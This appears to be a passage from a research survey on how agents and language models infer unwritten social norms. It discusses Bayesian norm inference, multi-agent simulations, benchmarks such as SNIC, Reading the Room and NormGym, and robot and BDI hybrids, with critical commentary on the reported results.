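The 2016 method needs a complete list of candidate norms, which is impossible if norms can have conditions of any length, such as "after moving a red block, and then a green one, and then …". Cranefield and Dhiman replace the list with a grammar that can generate infinitely many norms. The grammar gives each norm an initial probability, which is higher for short and general norms. The possibility that there is no norm gets the highest initial probability, 0.5.

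A program can't calculate the odds of infinitely many norms, so it samples them using a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo:

1. It generates a random norm from the grammar.
2. It picks a random part of the norm and replaces it with a newly generated part.
3. It calculates how well the old and new versions explain the observations, taking their initial probabilities into account. If the new version does better, the program is likely to adopt it. If it does worse, the program may still adopt it, which keeps the search from getting stuck.
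4. It records the current norm and returns to step 2.

After a long enough run, the share of records that contain a norm approximates the norm's probability. Cranefield and Dhiman also lower the initial probability of norms that explain the observations no better than the absence of norms. Otherwise the search would spend much of its time on norms about blocks that nobody moves.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that has to clear five blocks from part of a table divided into three zones. Under the norm, once a red block has gone to zone 1, the next block moved must go to zone 2, but a square block may go to zone 3. The observer knew how often the robot ignored the norm. When the rate was at most 25 per cent, the search could find the real norm, or an equivalent one, as the most probable explanation. At higher rates, "no norm" was sometimes rated more probable.

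Even then, precision was at least 77 per cent and recall at least 87 per cent. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the norm seldom applies. If one of the five blocks were red, for example, a robot that placed blocks at random would break the norm in at most 18 per cent of runs, so an observer could reach a precision of 82 per cent without learning anything. Cranefield and Dhiman don't report this baseline, and they tested only one norm.

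They checked whether their ten parallel searches had settled on the same answer and found that the searches had not. The standard measure of disagreement should fall towards 1 as the searches get longer, but it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. The program may still find the best norm this way, but an agent should not rely on the probabilities it reports. That is a considerable loss for an agent that must weigh a possible violation against the price of a ticket.

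### Norms between governments

All these tests used simulations. In *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020) applied the Bayesian method to real events. GDELT is a database of political events that software extracts from news reports. The researchers took events between pairs of governments from June 2018 to June 2019 and linked those that appeared in the same reports. This gave 513,906 sequences built from 20 types of event, such as consulting, threatening and providing aid.

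Murali and colleagues considered 1,640 candidate norms. Each obliges governments to do something or forbids them from doing it, either always or after a certain event. They counted three types of event as sanctions: disapproval, rejection and reduced relations. They left out threats and attacks because norms probably forbid these.

Because there is no plan library for foreign policy, the researchers estimated what governments would do without a norm by training a statistical model to predict each event from the ones before it. They then checked whether adding a norm improved the predictions.

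Murali and colleagues found 173 norms that were more likely than no norm, of which 154 were conditional obligations. Some of the highest-ranked were:

| Obligation | Compliance | Violations followed by a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| consult the other government | 22.5% | 1.1% |
| if the other government consults you, consult it in return | 49.7% | 1.9% |
| express an intention to cooperate | 3.2% | 0.4% |

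A test of the top norm used 58 artificial data sets generated from the statistical model alone. Adding the norm improved predictions for the real data but for none of the artificial sets, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

The test shows that the real sequences contain a pattern the statistical model missed, but not that the pattern is a norm. Some pairs of governments are on good terms and talk often, while others hardly talk. A model that first predicts whether a sequence will contain a consultation can capture this difference even if nobody believes that governments ought to consult.

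Murali and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that sanctions followed some violations of every norm they inferred. But governments criticise each other for many reasons, so the researchers would need to show that criticism is more common after a failure to consult than at other times. Governments consult 3 per cent of the time and almost never complain when consultation is missing, so it is hard to see it as an obligation.

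### Agents that assume everyone shares the same norms

A newcomer could also assume that the others share some set of norms, even though it doesn't know which. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that do this. A Markov game is a model in which several agents act in a series of states. Each agent receives its own rewards, and the next state depends on what all of them do. In their version, a norm is a rule that classes an agent's history as compliant or not, and an agent loses some reward when it breaks a norm it believes in.

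In the simulation, agents collect apples beside a river. Apples grow back faster where other apples are left on the trees, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Some agents are cleaners or farmers, and each has its own territory. For example, norms may forbid agents to pick apples on someone else's land, or oblige a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent polluted.

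The learner assumes that the others know the norms for certain and otherwise pursue their own rewards. It then updates its beliefs as follows:

1. For each candidate norm, it works out how valuable each action would be to another agent that followed this norm.
2. It assumes that agents usually, but not always, choose the more valuable actions.
3. It observes what the agent does, and raises the probability of the norms under which this action was likely.

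As in constraint inference, the learner therefore counts it as evidence of a norm when others pass up a reward, such as ripe apples on a neighbour's land. This handles the example of cheap flights through Amsterdam as long as the learner knows what the others want, which is easy to know when everyone wants the same thing, as with the apples.

Because the learner assumes that all the agents share the same norms, it can pool its observations of them and doesn't have to work out what each one believes about the norms. When it watched three experienced agents and considered 68 candidate norms, it became confident of most of the five real norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that agents need when they learn norms by trial and error, though their learner started with a list of candidates and a good model of its environment.

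The learner did less well on the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the learner counted the failures as evidence against the norm. The learner's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4.

The learner also accepted many norms that didn't exist:

| Time elapsed | Real norms found | Accepted norms that were real |
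|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% | 43% |
| 75% | 79% | 34% |
| 100% | 83% | 32% |

By the end, it had found about four of the five real norms and accepted roughly nine false ones. When only one real norm was in force, just 6 per cent of the norms it accepted were real.

Some of the false norms were side effects of real ones. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while it was more than 55 per cent polluted, and concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. Other false norms overlapped with real ones. An agent that cleans the river whenever pollution passes 30 per cent also seems to follow a norm of cleaning it above 40 per cent. An ideal Bayesian learner would recognise that the 30 per cent norm already explains the behaviour, but this learner updates each norm separately to keep the calculation manageable.

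### When the assumption makes itself true

In another experiment, agents died and novices replaced them. Three of the first six agents knew the norms. The ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tended to disappear even when agents lived for 600. Only two agents had each role, so a new cleaner had one other cleaner to learn from. Agents that were unsure of a norm also followed it on a trial basis and reconsidered every ten steps, so they often gave up cleaning before they had finished. The others then saw less cleaning and became less sure of the norm.

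Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also ran the simulation with three learners and no experienced agents, so there were no norms to discover. The learners still came to agree on some norms, without any punishment. Each tried out possible norms, and the others mistook these trials for the behaviour of someone who knew the rules. As the learners became more confident in a norm, they complied with it more often, which gave each other further evidence for it.

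Many of the resulting norms served no purpose. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call them "silly" and suspect that they persisted because the agents disliked breaking any norm they believed in. Any group made up largely of such learners runs the risk that a shared mistake will become what is arguably a real norm, because everybody believes in it and acts on it. This loop is close to what EMIL's designers called immergence, but it doesn't require any agent to tell another what it "must" do.

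The assumption would also mislead a newcomer to a group whose members follow different norms. If half the passengers on a train think phone calls are rude and the other half don't, the newcomer cannot represent the disagreement, and would treat the calls either as violations of a shared norm or as evidence that no norm exists.

*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) keeps much of this design but changes how quickly agents revise their beliefs. It compares the useless norms to the echo chambers of social networks. Its agents still assume that everyone shares the norms, so revising beliefs more slowly or smoothly may delay a shared mistake without exposing it.

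*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) addresses the need to specify every possibility in advance by using a language model to supply the parts of the model that depend on the situation. A probabilistic program infers, among other things, which shared expectations govern what two people do together. For the journey to Paris, the language model might well generate cheap flights as an alternative explanation to a ban. The observer would still need to see a price list, or somebody punished for going through London, to find out which explanation was right.

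## Language models as newcomers to a group with unknown rules

Someone must give a Bayesian observer its candidate norms, or at least a grammar for generating them. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, might need less help, because its training text contains many descriptions of people queuing, apologising and complaining about each other, and it can state a suspected norm in ordinary language.

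This breadth makes it hard to distinguish recognising a norm from recalling one. If a model instructs a robot to let passengers off the train before boarding, it may have inferred the norm from events on the platform or learned it in training. Some researchers test models on familiar norms, which mostly measures what the models learned in training, while others invent norms that cannot have appeared in the training data.

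### Norms the model already knows

Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five models that accept text and images: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-2.5VL, Intern-VL3 and LLaMa-4 Maverick. The models read 30 short stories about five norms, such as knocking before entering a room and not littering in a park. In some versions a character obeys the norm, and in others a character breaks it and a bystander either scolds them or does nothing. The models answered eight questions about each story, including what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

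GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL got more than 96 per cent of the answers right. The models did worse when they saw the same stories as comic strips, and all of them had difficulty with more complex norms, such as punishing people who fail to punish offenders. GPT-4o had an advantage because it had written the stories. The models could also tell from the questions that each story involved a norm, so they only had to say which one.

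Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, did not reveal this. In their test, called SNIC, somebody makes an ambiguous request such as "hand me the mug" in a room with one clean mug and two dirty ones. Someone who is serving drinks presumably wants the clean mug, and someone who is washing up wants a dirty one. Twelve models each judged 9,000 such scenes, first without help and then with a list of the relevant norms:

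| Model | Correct without the list | Correct with the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 46.6% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3 3B | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Average of all 12 | 44% | 70.5% |

Abrams and colleagues conclude that current models contain little knowledge of such implicit norms but can follow them once somebody states them. The evidence supports the second claim well, at least for the larger models, but the first is doubtful because people did not do much better. A program generated the 9,000 scenes from 51 originals, which Abrams and colleagues had shown to volunteers. Only half of the volunteers' answers named just the object that the norm was supposed to pick out, and about another third named it along with others. On the same 51 scenes, the models scored between 39 and 69 per cent without the list.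 The list may have helped mainly by specifying which norms the designers had in mind.

### A debate that shuts out strangers

In *Reading the Room* (2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues used norms that a model could not have known beforehand. A newcomer joins two "background" agents who are discussing difficult multiple-choice exam questions. The background agents follow a hidden norm and share their reasoning only with those who follow it too. Wynn and colleagues devised 48 norms, for example:

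- Every message must contain a tick.
- Every message must begin with the invented word "gramblix".
- Every message must use "drendal" in place of "and".
- Every message must contain the word "true" exactly twice.

If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the background agents answer only "No response." This punishment is less obvious than a waiter shouting at a customer for not tipping, so the newcomer has to work out both that it is being punished and why.

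The newcomer ran on Gemma-3 4B, a small model, and the background agents ran on GPT-5-nano. Each run covered 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion per question. The newcomer mostly watched the others at first, then took part more often as the run went on. It had an incentive to learn the norm because its answers improved when it could read the others' reasoning.

Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer only a memory, by adding a record of the last ten debates to its instructions. It rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed under 30 per cent, well below that of a newcomer that could read the others' reasoning unconditionally. Replacing the small model with a much stronger one, a version of Claude Sonnet, hardly helped the newcomer follow the norms.

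The newcomer was instructed to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others would not engage, so politely asking them to cooperate would have been a sensible response to silence. Its instructions did not mention norms. Human newcomers are not always told about local rules either, but they generally know that groups have them.

### Four ways to add a sense of norms

Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", which rewrites each of the newcomer's messages before the others see it. Like the recognition module in EMIL-A, it is separate from the rest of the agent. They tried four designs:

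| Module | Evidence it uses | How it arrives at a message |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | the background agents' debates | rewrites the message to match their style, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | the background agents' debates | describes the norm in a sentence or two, then rewrites the message to comply |
| Contrastive | those debates, plus the newcomer's messages that met with silence | looks for what the accepted messages have and the rejected ones lack |
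| Theory of Mind | messages from the background agents and the newcomer | estimates what each agent believes the norm is and how strongly it enforces it, then revises its own guess |

Each module ran on one of three language models. On average, the newcomer followed the norm in 69 per cent of cases with Gemma4 31B, 36 per cent with Qwen3 8B, and 35 per cent with GPT-5 Nano. Infer + Edit depended most on the model, scoring 63 per cent with Gemma4 31B, 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B. If a weak model describes the norm wrongly, every message it then rewrites will be wrong too.

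Direct Edit had the best average, 61 per cent, although it never states a norm. A high score in this debate therefore does not prove that an agent has recognised a norm, since an agent that copies the others' style can do just as well.

Compliance also depended on the type of norm. The newcomer included a required tick 79 per cent of the time but met the requirement to use "true" exactly twice only 6 per cent of the time. Keeping count throughout a message is difficult for these models even if they have identified the norm. Some differences are harder to explain. With Direct Edit and Qwen3 8B, the newcomer began its messages with the required word "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but with the required word "zorbax", which is equally meaningless, only 2 per cent of the time.

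Wynn and colleagues conclude that a newcomer needs some explicit machinery for norms. The modules helped a great deal, but besides a way of reasoning, they added extra calls to a language model, often a larger one than the newcomer's own. The instructions for the Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules also stated that a hidden norm existed and probably concerned wording, symbols or formatting. The newcomer therefore no longer had to discover that silence was a punishment, and it had a good idea of what to look for.

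Other instructions hindered the modules. The Contrastive module is told to use plain text without special characters when it rewrites a message, but many of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. This may be why it failed completely on some of them. The Theory of Mind module is told to ignore the length of messages, which can't help when the norm is to write fewer than 30 words. Better instructions might have raised some of the scores without changing the models.

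### Copying the quirks along with the norm

Members of real groups also have personal habits that nobody enforces. Wynn and colleagues added such habits to the debate. For example, the norm might require a smiley face, while one background agent also writes everything in lower case and another uses a lot of exclamation marks. A newcomer that understood the norm would adopt only the smiley face.

The newcomers copied the quirks too. Modules that were better at following the norm also copied quirks more, and many modules reproduced quirks more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take sanctions into account, copied quirks somewhat less than the others.

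The modules' written descriptions also misidentified norms, so careless editing does not fully explain this. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module identified it correctly but also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements. In another, the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module described a norm about "velmish" instead.

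The quirks came from the same list as the norms, so the newcomer could not tell from the star alone that it was only a habit. It could have noticed that one background agent used the star while the other did not, and that nobody objected. However, the Theory of Mind module received the background agents' messages without the senders' names, which made this harder to notice.

Copying everything can also be a sensible precaution. A passenger abroad who sees people stamp their tickets and then touch a brass plate by the door may well do both, since touching the plate takes almost no effort. Children also copy adults' useless actions, such as tapping a box before opening it, which psychologists call over-imitation. Several studies suggest that children do this because they take the action to be a norm, which would make over-imitation an early sign of understanding norms.

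However, Stefanie Keupp and colleagues reported in 2016 that preschoolers copied useless actions less when copying involved a material loss. Wynn and colleagues therefore tested whether language models would also copy less when copying had a drawback. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the background agents quirks that took many words, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or a timeline of at least six dated events. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. A selective imitator would have dropped long quirks such as the sonnet and kept short ones such as the smiley face.

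Instead, both exam accuracy and norm-following fell steeply with almost every combination of module and model. With Gemma4 31B, the best of the three models, both fell by more than half with every module. Wynn and colleagues infer that the newcomers kept copying and ran out of words before answering the question or complying with the norm. The largest falls were among the combinations that had copied most before, which supports this explanation.

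The result would be more convincing with a direct count of how often the newcomers still copied the quirks that took extra effort. Language models often show some of these quirks unprompted, such as setting out their reasoning in numbered steps. The comparison with children is loose, because the children faced a different task and did not have to infer a norm from silence.

Wynn and colleagues write about "modern LLMs" in general, but they ran their modules only on Gemma4 31B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano, always for a Gemma-3 4B newcomer. They tested Claude Sonnet with memory alone. The results on quirks therefore provide little evidence about larger models.

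### Stronger models and visible sanctions

Li and colleagues tested some larger models in NormGym, where the newcomer moves around a simulated café, shop or post office with five to nine other agents. Each place has one hidden norm, such as a ban on using a certain door or an oddly shaped queue. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red cross that everybody can see. After 200 steps, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is and then carries out new errands using this description.

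| Newcomer | Errands completed without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Four small open models | 0–3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| People (best result for each norm) | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was working out what the norm was. The figure for people overstates how well they typically did, because it counts only the best performance on each norm.

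Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol confuses quirks with norms. They took eight norms that it had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight, and it never described the habit as the norm. This is quite different from the result in the debate, although this test was easier because the model had already mastered these norms.

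The difference might be due to the model or to the sanction. A red cross appears at the moment of the offence and marks the offender, whereas "No response." could mean many things. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate, or Qwen3 8B with red crosses, would help separate the two explanations.

The larger models still made poor use of what happened to others. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other social groups. It then saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without getting a red cross, but revised its belief only after it received one itself. An observer using Bayes' rule would have dropped that belief much earlier.

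Li and colleagues tried to correct this weakness in a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by training it to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke a norm. On norms not seen in training, its success rate rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but it still hardly revised its beliefs after observing others.

### A robot with supplied norms and a borrowed voice

A designer can also combine a language model with a BDI agent, so that each makes up for what the other lacks. An early example is SONAR, the robot whose norms Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad wrote by hand. Its BDI agent chooses what the robot does, and its fuzzy rules interpret the situation and adjust the robot's manner. DialoGPT, a language model trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges, writes most of what the robot says but has no part in deciding which norms apply.

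In Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad's trial of SONAR, the robot recognised the situation and applied norms it had been given, although they say that SONAR enables robots to "recognize" social norms. For example, when the robot judged from its camera that someone was at a sociable distance, it followed a supplied norm and greeted her. Other norms covered when to lower its voice and how to address a superior.

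In the trial, 25 adults each talked to a small humanoid robot and carried out five tasks. "Success" in the table is the share of participants with whom the robot did what it should. "Accuracy" also takes into account how often it did so at the wrong moment:

| Task | What the robot should do | Success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | greet the person and ask her name | 96% | 96% |
| Wearing a captain's hat | act as a subordinate | 100% | 69% |
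| Telling a secret | reassure the person | 72% | 68% |
| Looking at an object | start talking about that object | 52% | 26% |
| Leaving | say goodbye | 64% | 57% |

Many of the mistakes came from perception or from simple rules. For instance, the robot was supposed to defer to a person wearing the hat, but it sometimes became deferential because it saw the hat on the table.

The participants also talked to a version of the robot with the same language model but without the norms. They rated the behaviour of the version with norms as more appropriate and enjoyed talking to it more. The version with norms took 1.87 seconds to reply on average, compared with 1.53 for the other, and no participant mentioned the difference. This is good evidence that explicit norms can improve a talking robot, though the version with norms also took the initiative more often, which may account for some of the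 preference.

The only thing SONAR can learn about norms is what their vague terms mean. A robot may have the rule "keep your voice low in situations to do with duty" but no information about how loud "low" is in a particular society. It measures how loudly people speak in such situations, then centres its definition of "low" on the average and bases the definition's width on how much the measurements vary. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested this only in simulation, with two invented societies, and left it out of the trial with people.

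The robot never learns a new rule this way. It measures how people behave rather than how they think they should behave, so in an office where everyone talks too loudly and resents the noise, it would learn to talk too loudly as well.

### Newer hybrids

Later designs use the language model for more tasks. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, an agent whose beliefs and plan conditions are ordinary sentences. A language model checks whether the beliefs imply a plan's condition, so the beliefs and the condition can be worded differently. This could help an agent that reads a notice about stamping tickets but has no symbol for "stamped" in its program. The survey also describes ChatBDI, which connects a language model to agents written in Jason.

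*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes BDI agents that write and test software with people. The agents are written in AgentSpeak and can query a language model while they run, for example to check whether a programming task is feasible before choosing a plan. Each agent also checks its goals, plans and actions against a list of norms, and would discard a plan that puts a password-like key in the code.

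These norms come from company policies, ethical guidelines and the people on the team, who can update them. The agents would not learn an unwritten rule, such as never sending changes for review late on a Friday, from their colleagues' reactions. The proposal is largely a plan for future research. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the individual agent but have not yet implemented the reasoning about norms among several agents.

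*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) describes a hybrid that does learn norms. A small language model, the learner, has short conversations with a character from China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia. Its task is to get something from the character, who grants it only if the learner respects a local norm that nobody explains. After each conversation, a judge gives the learner 1 for following the norm, 0 for partly following it, or −1 for breaking it. The learner then repeats the same situations.

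Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of memory. With the "BDI memory", the learner infers the character's beliefs, desires and intentions at every turn and stores the beliefs and desires as stand-ins for norms. With the "reflective memory", it looks back over the whole conversation and its score, then writes down general norms such as presenting business cards with both hands. The table shows average scores for the larger model in each of the three families they tested:

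| Memory | Gemma4-E4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| BDI | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Reflective | 0.34 | 0.01 | −0.03 |

The BDI memory helped the Gemma and Qwen models but made the Llama model worse. It also led to little improvement between rounds. Gemma4-E4B, for example, rose from 0.22 in the first round to an average of 0.25 in the next two, whereas with the reflective memory it rose from 0.19 to 0.34. Liu and colleagues suspect that updating the memory at every turn stores too many accidental details.

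The BDI memory shares little with BDI agents beyond the terms belief, desire and intention. The learner has no plan library or binding commitments, and it tracks the other person's mental states rather than its own. A person's desires are also a poor substitute for norms. A tired host may want a guest to leave early, but that does not make staying late a violation.

The learners also had help that a stranger would not get, because a judge that knew the norms graded every conversation. The norms belong to real cultures, so the models' training data may have described them, and a low score might have prompted a model to recall a custom rather than infer one. Gemma4-E4B also scored 0.12 points higher in situations it had not met before when it used the norms it had written down, but recall could explain this gain too.

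To reduce the role of recall, Liu and colleagues altered some norms, for example by changing respect for the elderly to respect for children, and did not name the character's culture. In 15 such scenarios, Gemma4-E4B scored −0.42 without a memory and −0.03 with the reflective memory. It had apparently learned something, but it still broke these norms slightly more often than it fully followed them. Liu and colleagues did not test the BDI memory on the altered norms.
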